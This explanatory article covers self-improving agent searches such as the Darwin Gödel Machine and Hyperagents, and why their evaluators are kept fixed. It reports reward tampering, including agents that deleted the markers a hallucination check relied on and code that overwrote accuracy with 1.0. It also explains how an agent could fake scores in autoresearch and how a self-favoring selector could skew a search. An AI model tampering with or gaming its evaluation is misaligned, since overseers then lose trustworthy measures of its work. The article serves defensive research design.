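# Keeping the evaluator fixed while self-improving agents evolve

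## How self-improving agent search works

Self-improving agent search builds AI agents by having them write the code of their own successors. An agent here is a program that runs a large language model on a task. It sends the model instructions, gives it tools such as a command line and a file editor, and decides what to do with each reply. Researchers call this program the harness or scaffold. The harness matters because the same model can fail a task under one harness and solve it under another that lets it read long files in pieces or try again after a mistake. The search keeps the model unchanged and looks for better harnesses. An agent rewrites its own harness, an automatic test scores the new version, and the new version may later rewrite itself in turn.

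Much of the current work builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper of the same name. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The DGM requires no proof and instead tests each rewrite on a benchmark.

### One child's path through the loop

The DGM began with a single coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files. The DGM's main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real issue reports on open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The agent sees the issue report and the project's code from before the fix, and it has to produce a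 code change. Software then runs tests that the agent has never seen. Some of them fail on the old code and pass only once the problem is fixed, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

Each iteration starts from the archive, the store of all working agents that the search has produced so far. A selection rule draws one of them as the parent, favoring agents with high scores and few children. Suppose it draws the original agent, which failed a task because it overwrote a long file and lost part of it. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses the failure using the parent's code, the log of the failed attempt, the parent's proposed code change, and the benchmark's tests with their results. Its instructions are to find one improvement that would help on any project and to phrase it like a GitHub issue. Here the improvement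 might be an editor that replaces one passage without changing the rest of the file.

The parent handles this request like any other coding job, except that the project is its own source code. The result is the child, a copy of the parent with a new editing tool. (The real search did add such a tool.)

Scoring is expensive, so it happens in stages. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. The child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive attempts another 140, for 200 in total. The child in this example solved 27 of 60, or 45%, so it would attempt all 200 if no more than one archived agent had done better.

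If the child runs and can still edit a codebase, it then enters the archive with its score. Only 51.3% of the agents from the SWE-bench run could edit code, and the search discarded the rest.

An agent can't see the benchmark's tests while it attempts a task, but the o1 model reads them, and its advice shapes the child's code. The child's code could therefore, in principle, contain hints about the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of solutions tailored to particular tests.

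### The separate roles

Several jobs are mixed together in this loop, and the argument about what may safely change depends on keeping them apart.

| Part | Job | In the DGM |
|---|---|---|
| Task agent | Attempts the tasks and receives a score | The coding agent |
| Meta agent | Rewrites agents to make new ones | The same coding agent, working from o1's request |
| Archive | Stores all the agents made so far | Every child that can still edit code |
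| Parent selector | Decides which archived agents get to produce modified copies | A fixed formula in the outer loop |
| Evaluator | Turns an agent into a score | The benchmark's tasks and tests, and the code that runs them |

The evaluator is everything used to score an agent, including the tasks, correct answers and scoring code. The grader is the part of the evaluator that judges an output. SWE-bench's grader is a test suite, but a grader can also be another kind of program or a language model that reads the output and marks it. The file layout of the *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository reflects this division, with the agent's code in one file and a folder of tools, the outer loop starting from another file, and each benchmark's scoring code in its own folder.

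In the DGM, one program is both task agent and meta agent. This works because the tasks and the rewriting are both programming, so an agent that gets better at fixing code should also get better at modifying its own. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that this does not hold for other kinds of task, since an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not thereby get better at editing its source code. Their system puts a task agent and a meta agent into one editable program, so the search can improve both. They evolved such programs on two jobs, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing reward functions for a simulated robot, and then transferred parts of them to a third, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred meta agent alone, kept fixed for 50 iterations, raised test accuracy by 0.620 on a scale from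 0 to 1. The transferred task agent alone raised it by 0.100, and the two together by 0.630. Skill at making agents evidently differs from skill at the tasks, at least when the tasks are not programming.

### Why the search keeps weak agents

Papers on these systems call the search "open-ended". According to *Hyperagents*, the wider literature uses the term for systems that keep inventing new and increasingly complex things without a fixed objective. The DGM is open-ended in a narrower sense. Its objective, the benchmark score, never changes, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, including those that score badly.

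A useful change may lower an agent's score at first. For example, a new tool can confuse an agent until a later edit makes clear when to use it. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from the company that developed the system with university researchers, likewise reports that some weaker ancestors had features that led to large gains in their descendants.

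After 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. This matched the best open-source agent whose result the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. Besides the finer editor, the search had added ways to make several attempts at a task, use a model to choose the best one, and take earlier attempts into account. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

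Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed. When the original agent did all the rewriting instead of the improved agents, the best score was 39.0%, with most of the progress coming early. When they removed the archive, so that each new agent had to build on the latest working version, the search reached only 23.0%, because one bad rewrite became the starting point for everything after it. A greedy version that always chose the top scorer as parent reached 39.7%. On these figures, most of the archive's benefit comes from being able to return to a good agent, and using weaker agents as parents adds another ten points.

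The ten-point gaps call for some caution because the SWE-bench results appear to come from a single run of each version. The team repeated the full DGM only on Polyglot, a cheaper coding benchmark. A score of 50% on 200 tasks also has a standard error of about 3.5 points, not counting variation between runs. The collapse without an archive is too large to be explained by this noise.

The 50.0% score is now out of date as a measure of coding ability. By February 2026 the best published score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions or required features missing from the problem description. Leading models could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. OpenAI recommended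 SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

Later systems have kept the basic loop and changed parts of it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces a line from the DGM to the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a potential parent by the results of all its descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the evidence used for each rewrite. The DGM bases its diagnosis on one failed attempt, while the Mendel Gödel Machine can compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. With a small Qwen model, its starting agent solved 68.3% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. The search raised this to 78.3%, compared with 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on the same budget.

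### Why the evaluator is a special case

The task agent and the meta agent in this loop are already open to improvement, and a system could also revise almost everything else, including its parent selector and the way it stores past results. The evaluator is different because it defines what counts as an improvement.

The notation of Liu and colleagues makes the point compactly. Let r(a, τ) be 1 if agent a solves task τ and 0 if it does not, and let D be the collection from which the tasks come. The quality of an agent is then its average result over those tasks:

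U(a) = E[r(a, τ)], with τ drawn from D.

A child a′ improves on its parent a if U(a′) is greater than U(a). The comparison makes sense only if U, which consists of the tasks and verdicts that the evaluator supplies, is the same for both. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 60 tasks and scores 50%. If its child removes 20 of the unsolved tasks from the list and solves the same 30 as before, it scores 75% without being a better agent. The problem can also arise without cheating. If someone replaces easy tasks with harder ones for good reasons, a better agent may score lower than its parent did. Once the evaluator changes along with the agents, a change in score is no longer evidence of a better or worse agent.

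Most designs therefore freeze the evaluator, leaving it unchanged for all or a stated part of the search, so that scores are comparable. They may also quarantine it by storing it where the agents cannot write to it and, in stricter designs, cannot read it either. This guards against tampering, which is raising the score by changing the scoring process or the records it relies on.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example of tampering in which two lines of a long, mostly harmless code change overwrite the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it. An edit can also make an agent look better by altering how the agent runs, which version the search retains, or what information passes to later iterations. Children inherit their parents' code, so one such edit can persist through a line of descendants. In a side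 experiment on hallucination, some of the DGM's own agents tampered by removing the markers that the scoring function needed.

Evaluation gaming is raising the score without tampering with the evaluator or doing the intended task better. For example, a program games its evaluator if it recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, even though every test runs as written. An agent can do this even when it has no way to modify the evaluator. Some definitions are broader. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts any action that developers or users did not intend and that the evaluation function scores highly, which would include tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives a practical reason to separate the two for agents that learn from a reward signal. The remedy for gaming is a more accurate measure, while the remedy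 for tampering is more secure software and hardware around the measure.

Evaluation gaming is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A test suite is a proxy for working software, and the two agree well enough until a search starts selecting for whatever passes the tests. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the gap between score and true quality as a property of the evaluator, regardless of the agents' intentions, and notes that the gap widens as the search optimizes harder. Even random edits would eventually find the same flaws in the evaluator if the search kept the edits that raised the score.

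### Validation data and test data

If a search uses an evaluator often enough, the top scores will be inflated, even if nobody tampers with the evaluator or games it. The highest-scoring of 80 agents is probably good, but it probably also got lucky on those particular tasks. Researchers therefore divide their tasks into a validation set, which they use to choose among agents during the search, and a held-out test set, which they use only after the search ends. Because the test set played no part in the choice, selection doesn't inflate the agent's score on it.

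The paper-review experiment in *Hyperagents* used separate training, validation and test sets of 100 papers each. Agents could study their results on the training papers when they rewrote themselves, the validation papers determined which agents became parents, and the test papers were used only for the final score. The DGM's 50.0% on SWE-bench is a validation score, because the tasks behind it also influenced which agents reproduced. Zhang and colleagues also ran the evolved harness with another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original harness. This is good evidence that the harness does not depend on one model's quirks, but it comes from the same 200 tasks.

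Held-out tasks expose an agent that has adapted to particular training problems. But if the same faulty grader marks both the training and held-out tasks, an agent that exploits the fault will do well on both. *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) acknowledges that keeping its test tasks away from the agents prevents direct leakage but does not stop them from gaming the training score.

Some systems repair a faulty grader while the search is running. They can use a learned grader, which is itself a model or an agent, so that training or evolution can improve it just as it improves the agents. Co-evolution means changing the grader and the agents in the same search, each in response to the other. This requires comparing graders as well as agents, to decide whether a new grader is better than the old one. One option is to judge the graders against an anchor, a fixed set of trusted labels or tests.

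## Which parts stay fixed, and how they are protected

An evaluator consists of task data, labels (the correct answers or, for coding tasks, the tests) and scoring code, and a designer can protect each separately. The budget of iterations and computing time, the underlying language model and the parent selector are outside the evaluator but also affect what a score means. An agent that could switch to a stronger model or give itself an extra hour per task would score higher even if its harness were no better.

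### Who may edit what

Three systems that Jeff Clune co-authored keep different parts fixed. The earliest is ADAS, which Hu, Lu and Clune presented in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). They divide the search into a space of possible agents, an algorithm for exploring it, and an evaluation function that scores each candidate. Their meta agent, which ran on GPT-4, never changes. It reads the archive of earlier agents and their scores, then writes a new design as one Python function that takes in a task and returns an answer. The researchers supply the rest of the program, including the code that calls the model. The meta agent checks each design twice for novelty before the search scores it on validation tasks. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets up to five chances to repair it.

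In the DGM, agents rewrite their own code, but a fixed diagnosis step using o1 determines what they work on. DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H), the system from *Hyperagents*, removes that step. Each of its agents, called a hyperagent, combines a task agent and a meta agent and chooses its own changes.

| Part | ADAS | DGM | DGM-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task data and labels | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
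| Scoring code | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Number of iterations | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Underlying model | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Parent selector | None; the meta agent reads the archive | Researchers | Researchers, except in one side experiment |
| Choice of what to improve next | Fixed meta agent | Fixed diagnosis step | The evolving agent |
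| Meta agent | Researchers | The evolving agent | The evolving agent |
| Task agent | Fixed meta agent | The evolving agent | The evolving agent |

From one system to the next, the researchers handed over more of the work of making agents, but no part of the evaluator.

### The boundary in DGM-H and the reasons for it

A hyperagent may change its prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and control flow, as well as how it parses outputs and how often it calls the model. Each iteration has a time limit. The evaluator, task data, model, number of iterations and parent selector stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues keep these parts fixed to ensure safety, prevent evaluation gaming and keep runs comparable.

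Fixing the evaluator makes scores comparable, but the claim that it prevents gaming is too strong, because a fixed evaluator can still have flaws to exploit. In their safety discussion, Zhang and colleagues recommend diverse and "periodically refreshed" evaluations, along with held-out tests and human oversight. Refreshing an evaluator means changing it, so even defenders of a fixed evaluator do not expect one version to last forever.

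The boundary limits what a rewrite can affect, but much of the safety comes from other precautions. The team ran all agent-written code in containers with a restricted workspace, no general internet access, and limits on time, memory and computing power. It also logged every code change. The meta agent's starting instruction is to modify "any part of the codebase" at a given location. The instruction includes no exceptions, so the software around the agent has to enforce the limits.

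Zhang and colleagues kept the DGM's outer loop, including archive maintenance and parent selection, fixed because they lacked the computing budget to evolve it. They expected that evolving it could take exponentially more compute for the same improvement. In their safety discussion, they also suggest permanently keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so that it could evaluate the rest and halt it. The later *Hyperagents* paper instead treats the fixed part as something to reduce, and names evaluation protocols, the execution environment and eventually the hardware as parts that future systems might modify.

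### Three kinds of protection

A statement such as "the agent has no access to the tests" can refer to three different protections. The most basic is to deny write access, so that the agent cannot alter the tasks, the scoring code or the stored scores.

Designers can also hide the scoring code. The agent then cannot find a flaw in the grader by reading it, although the search may still find one by chance, since it favors whatever scores well. Finally, designers can hide the results on a given set of tasks, as researchers do with a held-out test set, so that the agent never learns how it or its ancestors did. They cannot hide all the results, because a meta agent without any feedback would not know whether its changes helped.

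A system can have one of these protections without the others. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a search in which short-lived agents propose programs. Between rounds, a meta agent identifies which approaches succeeded and writes guidance for the next agents. This meta agent "sees the search traces and outcomes but not the evaluator". The search agents also declare which earlier programs they built on, and the platform keeps its own log of what they retrieved and read, so a false declaration would conflict with the log.

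ADAS gives its meta agent numerical scores but not the logs behind them. Hu and colleagues saw this as a shortcoming, because the logs contain information about why an agent failed, and proposed letting the meta agent analyze them.

The DGM took that step, and its evaluator is fixed but not secret, since o1 reads the official tests and the log of their results. Zhang and colleagues checked manually for hard-coded solutions, and they also point to how well the agents transfer. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot benchmark, which the search had never used, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Answers copied from SWE-bench's tests could not have helped there. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original.

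The DGM's side experiment on hallucination shows why hiding the scoring code is not enough. The experiment aimed to stop the model from pretending to have used tools. Zhang and colleagues hid the functions that detected this, having found that agents exploited the measure more often when they could read the functions. But the functions looked for markers written by the agent's own code, which the agent could edit. One agent removed the code that wrote the markers and received a perfect score.

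The DGM-H's meta agent can read earlier agents and their training results, but not the test tasks. Some hyperagents used this access to build a memory file recording which versions had worked and why. One found that its paper reviewer was accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. It corrected the bias, and accuracy rose to 63%. It could hardly have noticed the problem without access to its results. The meta agent can also see how many iterations remain, though it cannot add more. Some evolved versions used this number to plan large changes early and cautious ones near the end.

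This arrangement still has two weaknesses. Polyglot and the robot task had no validation set, so the training scores that the meta agent could study also determined which agents reproduced. For paper review, the labels are public conference decisions. The model may have seen some of them during its own training, and file permissions cannot prevent that. Zhang and colleagues list memorization of public outcomes among the things a stronger experiment would control for.

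### The same split in simpler designs

Many program searches divide the work the same way, but more simply. *GRAFT* (2026) evolves a population of agents, each an executable Python program, and scores them all on a fixed validation set. It returns the highest-scoring agent in the final population.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, evolves programs rather than agents. The user writes an evaluation function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers. The user also marks the blocks of code that the language models may rewrite, and the rest of the code stays fixed. This setup suits problems such as finding faster ways to multiply matrices, where software can check whether an answer is correct and measure how good it is.

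Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) divides the work by file. In this small repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent spends the night trying to improve the training of a language model:

- `train.py` contains the model and its training loop, and the agent edits it.
- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions, and a person edits it.
- `prepare.py` contains the data preparation and the evaluation function, and carries the label "do not modify".

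Each training run lasts five minutes, which allows about twelve experiments an hour and gives every version the same amount of time. The score is the bits per byte the model needs to encode validation text, so lower is better. Karpathy chose this measure because it does not depend on the model's vocabulary size, which would otherwise make some changes look better or worse than they are. The agent keeps a change if the score improves and reverts it if not.

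Only an instruction protects the evaluation file, `prepare.py`. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a reader's notes on the code, nothing stops the agent from rewriting the evaluation function or removing the time limit. Making the file read-only would not fully solve the problem. The five-minute limit is a constant in `prepare.py`, but the loop that enforces it is in `train.py`, along with the lines that call the evaluation function and print the score. An agent could therefore print any score without changing `prepare.py`. A more secure design would have a separate process load the trained model, compute the score and store it.

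According to the same notes, the instruction is enough, at least for this setup with Claude. This is one reader's untested impression. Other researchers have since measured how much difference locking the scoring code makes, and a later section covers their results.

### What DGM-H achieved inside its boundary

In the paper-review experiment, agents read the full text of each paper, and the labels came from ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. Zhang and colleagues ran each version of the system five times, for 100 iterations each, on paper review and the robot task together. The table gives median accuracy on the test papers for the best agent from each run.

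| Version | Median accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.590–0.750 |
| DGM with its diagnosis step rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.570–0.650 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0–0.510 |
| DGM-H with the initial meta agent doing all the rewriting | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 | 0.0–0.560 |

The initial agent also scored 0.0, because the scoring code could not read the format of its verdicts. Part of the early progress was therefore learning the format. The hyperagent that accepted almost every paper was right about half the time, which implies that "accept" was the correct verdict for roughly half the papers. An agent that guessed in the correct format would therefore score about 0.5, so the improvement in judgment is closer to 0.2 than to 0.7. An existing AI reviewer from The AI Scientist-v2 scored 0.630, which is within the DGM-H's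 confidence interval.

The format problem also affects how to interpret the ablations. A median of 0.0 over five runs means that the best agent scored zero in at least three of them. Those runs probably never produced a readable verdict. The results are therefore good evidence that the search needed both an archive and an improving meta agent to get past the format problem, but much weaker evidence about how much either contributes to judging papers well.

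The comparison with the hand-customized DGM avoids most of this difficulty, since that version learned to give readable answers. DGM-H had the higher median, but the difference was not statistically significant. An editable meta agent did about as well as human customization, which is useful when nobody has time to customize the system for each new task. In coding, the editable meta agent brought no visible advantage. DGM-H rose from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the original DGM rose from 0.142 to 0.307.

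In the transfer experiment on Olympiad mathematics, an agent had to give each solution one of four grades, and its score was the share of its grades that matched those of human experts. Zhang and colleagues measured the meta agent's skill with imp@50 ("improvement at 50"). The meta agent stays fixed and gets 50 attempts to produce a better task agent. The researchers select the agent that scores best on the validation set, and imp@50 is its test score minus the starting agent's. If the test score rises from 0.10 to 0.40, for example, imp@50 is 0.30.

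The gain of 0.630 from transferring whole hyperagents is a median imp@50. The initial meta agent and the meta agents from the hand-customized DGM both achieved 0.0. When the team transferred only the meta agent, all five runs gained between 0.55 and 0.66, so the effect does not depend on one lucky run. But the starting agent again scored 0.0 because of its output format, so the gain again includes the improvement from fixing the format.

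Longer runs suggest that the transferred experience mostly saves time. After 200 iterations in which the meta agent could also keep improving, searches that started with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and searches from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The clearest evidence of better grading comes from a run that started with ProofAutoGrader, a published, human-designed grader. Accuracy rose modestly, from 0.561 to 0.601, on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search. The gain cannot be due to output format, because ProofAutoGrader already gave readable answers. Most of it came from solutions that deserved partial or nearly full marks, which ProofAutoGrader had tended to call simply right or wrong.

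### Why progress may level off

Improvement in DGM-H plateaus within a few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation signal may be responsible, and they propose evolving the tasks, the evaluators and the search strategy along with the agents. If they are right, keeping these parts fixed limits how much agents can improve, because further iterations on the same 100 training papers would help little once agents have learned what they can from them.

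No experiment in *Hyperagents* tests this explanation, and other explanations are possible. Peer reviewers often disagree, which limits how accurately any agent can predict their decisions. The underlying model is also fixed. In ADAS, the best evolved agents beat the best hand-designed ones by 13.6 points in reading comprehension and 14.4 in mathematics, but by only 3 points on graduate-level science questions. Hu and colleagues suspected that the model lacked the scientific knowledge, which a better harness could not supply.

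Zhang and colleagues let the agents modify only one part of the outer loop, the parent selector, and the agents' versions did not outperform the handwritten rule.

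## The rule that chooses which agents reproduce

An agent's score affects the search only through the parent selector, which determines which lineages continue. The selector therefore acts as a second evaluator, even though it doesn't set scores. Two searches with identical tasks, labels and scoring code can end with very different agents if their selectors differ. In the DGM, for example, always choosing the top scorer as parent lowered the SWE-bench score by about ten points.

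### How DGM-H draws a parent

DGM-H, which keeps its selector out of the agents' reach in all but one experiment, weighs an agent's score against the number of children it already has. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the three highest scores in the archive. This midpoint, m, rises as the archive improves.
2. Convert each agent's score α into a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid: s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − m))). An agent exactly at the midpoint gets 0.5. The 10 sets the sharpness. Well below the midpoint, each further drop of 0.10 in score divides s by about 2.7.
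3. Divide s by one plus the agent's number of working children, n, to get its weight: w = s / (1 + n).
4. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The result is the agent's chance of becoming a parent in each draw.

Suppose four agents have the scores and children shown below. For simplicity, the example omits the rest of the archive, including those children. The midpoint is the average of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, which is 0.40.

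| Score | Children | s | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.731 | 0.146 | 19% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 32% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 34% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 15% |

The best agent is not the most likely parent, because it already has four children, each of which was a chance to produce something better. If none of the four agents had children, their chances of being chosen would be 45%, 31%, 17% and 7%. The discount for having children is strong because s can never exceed 1, so after one child even an outstanding agent weighs no more than a childless agent at the midpoint.

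Other searches use similar rules. *RSI-Opt* (2026), which evolves agents that design optimizers for model training, uses the archive's median score as the midpoint. With the same sharpness, that would raise the weakest agent's chance in the example to 18%. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) uses the same discount for children, on the grounds that it "damps runaway selection of a single lineage" within a generation. But the discount applies to each agent separately, and each new child starts with a count of zero, so a large family of good agents can still receive most of the draws.

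### Judging an agent by its descendants

A benchmark score measures how well an agent does its tasks. For choosing a parent, the more relevant question is whether rewriting that agent will lead to better ones. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, built a selector around this second quality. They borrow the biological term "clade", meaning an ancestor together with all its descendants, and define an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected quality of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

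CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], with a′ ranging over the final clade of a.

A search with access to the true CMP could provably reproduce the decisions of the original Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent's quality matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. No real search has this access, because the true CMP depends on agents that do not exist yet.

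The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by dividing the total number of tasks that an agent and its descendants (its clade) have solved by the total they have attempted. Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and all six agents attempt 60 tasks. A solves 30 and its children solve 21 and 24, while B solves 24 and its children solve 30 and 36. A itself scores higher than B, 50% against 40%, but B's clade scores higher than A's, with 90 of 180 tasks solved against 75 of 180.

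HGM then picks a parent by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among uncertain options. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution based on the successes and failures of that agent's clade, then picks the agent with the highest number. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so its agent is sometimes picked despite a modest average. The distributions narrow as the budget runs out, which shifts the search toward clades that have done well.

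HGM also separates testing from reproduction. The DGM tests each new child on a batch of tasks, while HGM runs one task at a time and can test an older agent instead of a new one. It creates a new agent only when the archive holds at most N^0.6 agents, where N is the number of tests so far. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents.

### How badly an agent's own score predicts its descendants

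Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared the two signals on finished search trees from HGM, the DGM and SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent that always modifies the best version so far. They measured how well each search's selection signal for an agent correlated with the best score among that agent's descendants. For HGM, they left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant, since including them would have made the prediction partly circular. The table gives correlations weighted by the number of tests behind each prediction.

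| Signal | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, in SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Own score, in the DGM | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Pooled clade score, in HGM | 0.778 | 0.626 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicts how well its descendants will do. It is harder to tell how much better the clade score is, because each row comes from a different search tree. Without the weighting, HGM's lead on SWE-bench shrinks, with HGM at 0.512, SICA at 0.444 and the DGM at 0.406. The clade scores also come from finished trees, so they include results the search did not have when it chose which agents would reproduce. For an agent with no descendants, the clade score is the same as its own score.

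HGM, the DGM and SICA each started from an agent that solved 40.0% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each search had a budget of 800 tests. HGM reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and SICA, which ran into repeated errors partway through, 50.0%. HGM's lead over the DGM was two tasks. The difference in computing time was larger, at 517 CPU-hours for HGM and 1,231 for the DGM, but it reflects HGM's flexible testing and parallel execution as well as its choice of parents. A longer HGM run produced an agent that solved 40.1% of tasks that the search had never used, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent. HGM's grader stayed fixed throughout. A later section covers the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), which describes a search that builds on HGM and also replaces its grader.

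An independent test also found that the top scorer is often not the most improvable agent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, assembled four groups of four evolved agents and had each agent produce three children through the same rewriting procedure. In every group, the agent with the highest test score was not the one whose children improved on it most. They then applied three existing selection rules, including DGM-H's, to the same groups. On banking tasks, the rules picked the most improvable parent 17.5% and 8.8% of the time on average, below the 25% expected from random choice. On command-line tasks, the averages were 59.5% and 55.7%.

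But the measure puts high scorers at a disadvantage because it subtracts the parent's score from its children's. A strong parent's children have less room to improve on it, and a parent that scored well by luck looks worse when its children are less lucky. In one banking group, even the "best" parent had children that averaged 2.0 points below it. The search is ultimately meant to find good descendants, and a strong parent may produce them even if its children improve on it only slightly.

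*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) looked at descendants' final scores instead, in a search for new reinforcement-learning algorithms. In 11 of 21 rounds, the top-scoring parent did not lead to the strongest descendant. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents from the same round, the lower-scoring parent led to the stronger descendant. That is no better than chance, but all of these parents had already passed selection, so the figures are weak evidence of how well scores separate good agents from poor ones.

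### Letting the agents write the rule

Zhang and colleagues tested whether DGM-H could find a good selector by itself. The search started by choosing parents at random. At each iteration, the newest agent in the archive supplied the code that picked the next parents. Those parents produced children, whose code could include a changed selection rule, and the fixed evaluator scored the children. The researchers compared this version with permanent random selection and the handcrafted rule, running each five times. The scores are averages over the test tasks for paper review and robot reward design, on which the initial agent scored 0.030.

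| Selector | Test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Editable, starting from random | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handcrafted | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Significance was hard to reach with five runs, because the Wilcoxon signed-rank test that the team used can give p < 0.05 with five pairs only if all five differences point the same way. The ordering is plausible, but the experiment does not establish that editing the selector helps or that handcrafting it is better. Random selection also did surprisingly well, which suggests that much of the progress in these domains does not depend on choosing parents cleverly.

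In every run, the agents replaced random selection within the first few iterations with a version of the upper confidence bound (UCB), a classic rule for balancing promising options against neglected ones. It adds a bonus to each agent's rescaled score:

bonus = c × √(ln(total children + 1) / (agent's children + 1)).

The bonus shrinks as an agent has more children, so UCB combines the same two factors as the handcrafted rule. If c is 1 and the scores in the earlier example are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, UCB ranks the four agents in the same order as the handcrafted rule, with the 0.30 agent first and the 0.50 agent third.

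Other versions used a softmax function to turn scores into probabilities, with a "temperature" that controls how strongly the draw favors high scorers. Some adjusted the temperature to the size of the archive or to recent progress. Later rules added bonuses for diversity, recency and elite performance, and several raised the exploration bonus when progress stalled. One raised it by 40% whenever score variance fell below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this growing complexity made the rules too sensitive to their settings, so no strong rule emerged consistently across runs.

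### How an editable selector could go wrong

The experiment did not test whether an editable selector can do harm. The risks described here are analysis, based on how the algorithm works.

The most obvious risk is that the rule favors the lineage of the agent that wrote it. The newest agent supplies the rule, and its successor inherits code from whichever parent the rule picks. Suppose 2 of 40 archived agents carry a certain rule. If the rule picks parents at random, the next child has a 5% chance of inheriting it, but if it always picks one of its carriers, the next child inherits it unless that child's code changes the rule. Rules that pick their own carriers can therefore come to control the search without any agent intending it, whether or not they produce better agents.

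A milder version could arise from an ordinary design choice. The newest agent always supplies the rule, so a bonus for agents that joined the archive recently would favor the agent that supplies it. At the extreme, the newest agent would always choose itself. The archive would still exist, but the search would behave like the version of the DGM without an archive, which barely improved.

A frozen scorer limits the damage because the rule cannot change any agent's score. If an early agent scores 0.50 and a self-favoring lineage then uses 60 iterations to produce agents that score 0.30, the search can still return the 0.50 agent. Researchers could also see what had happened from the family tree. But the 60 iterations would still be wasted, and other lineages might have produced better agents with them.

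The selector can also magnify a scoring error. If a fifth agent with no children got a false score of 1.0 in the earlier example, the midpoint would rise to 0.63 and the handcrafted rule would give that agent an 88% chance in the next draw. The four correctly scored agents would share the remaining 12%. The discount for children would gradually reduce the fifth agent's share, but an agent-written rule could weaken that discount or add a large bonus for elite agents. Freezing the scorer does not prevent this if the false score comes from a flaw already in the scorer.

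An editable selector has to read the scores it ranks, so its code could also save them where later agents can read them, unless the surrounding software prevents it. In paper review, these scores come from validation papers that agents are not supposed to study.

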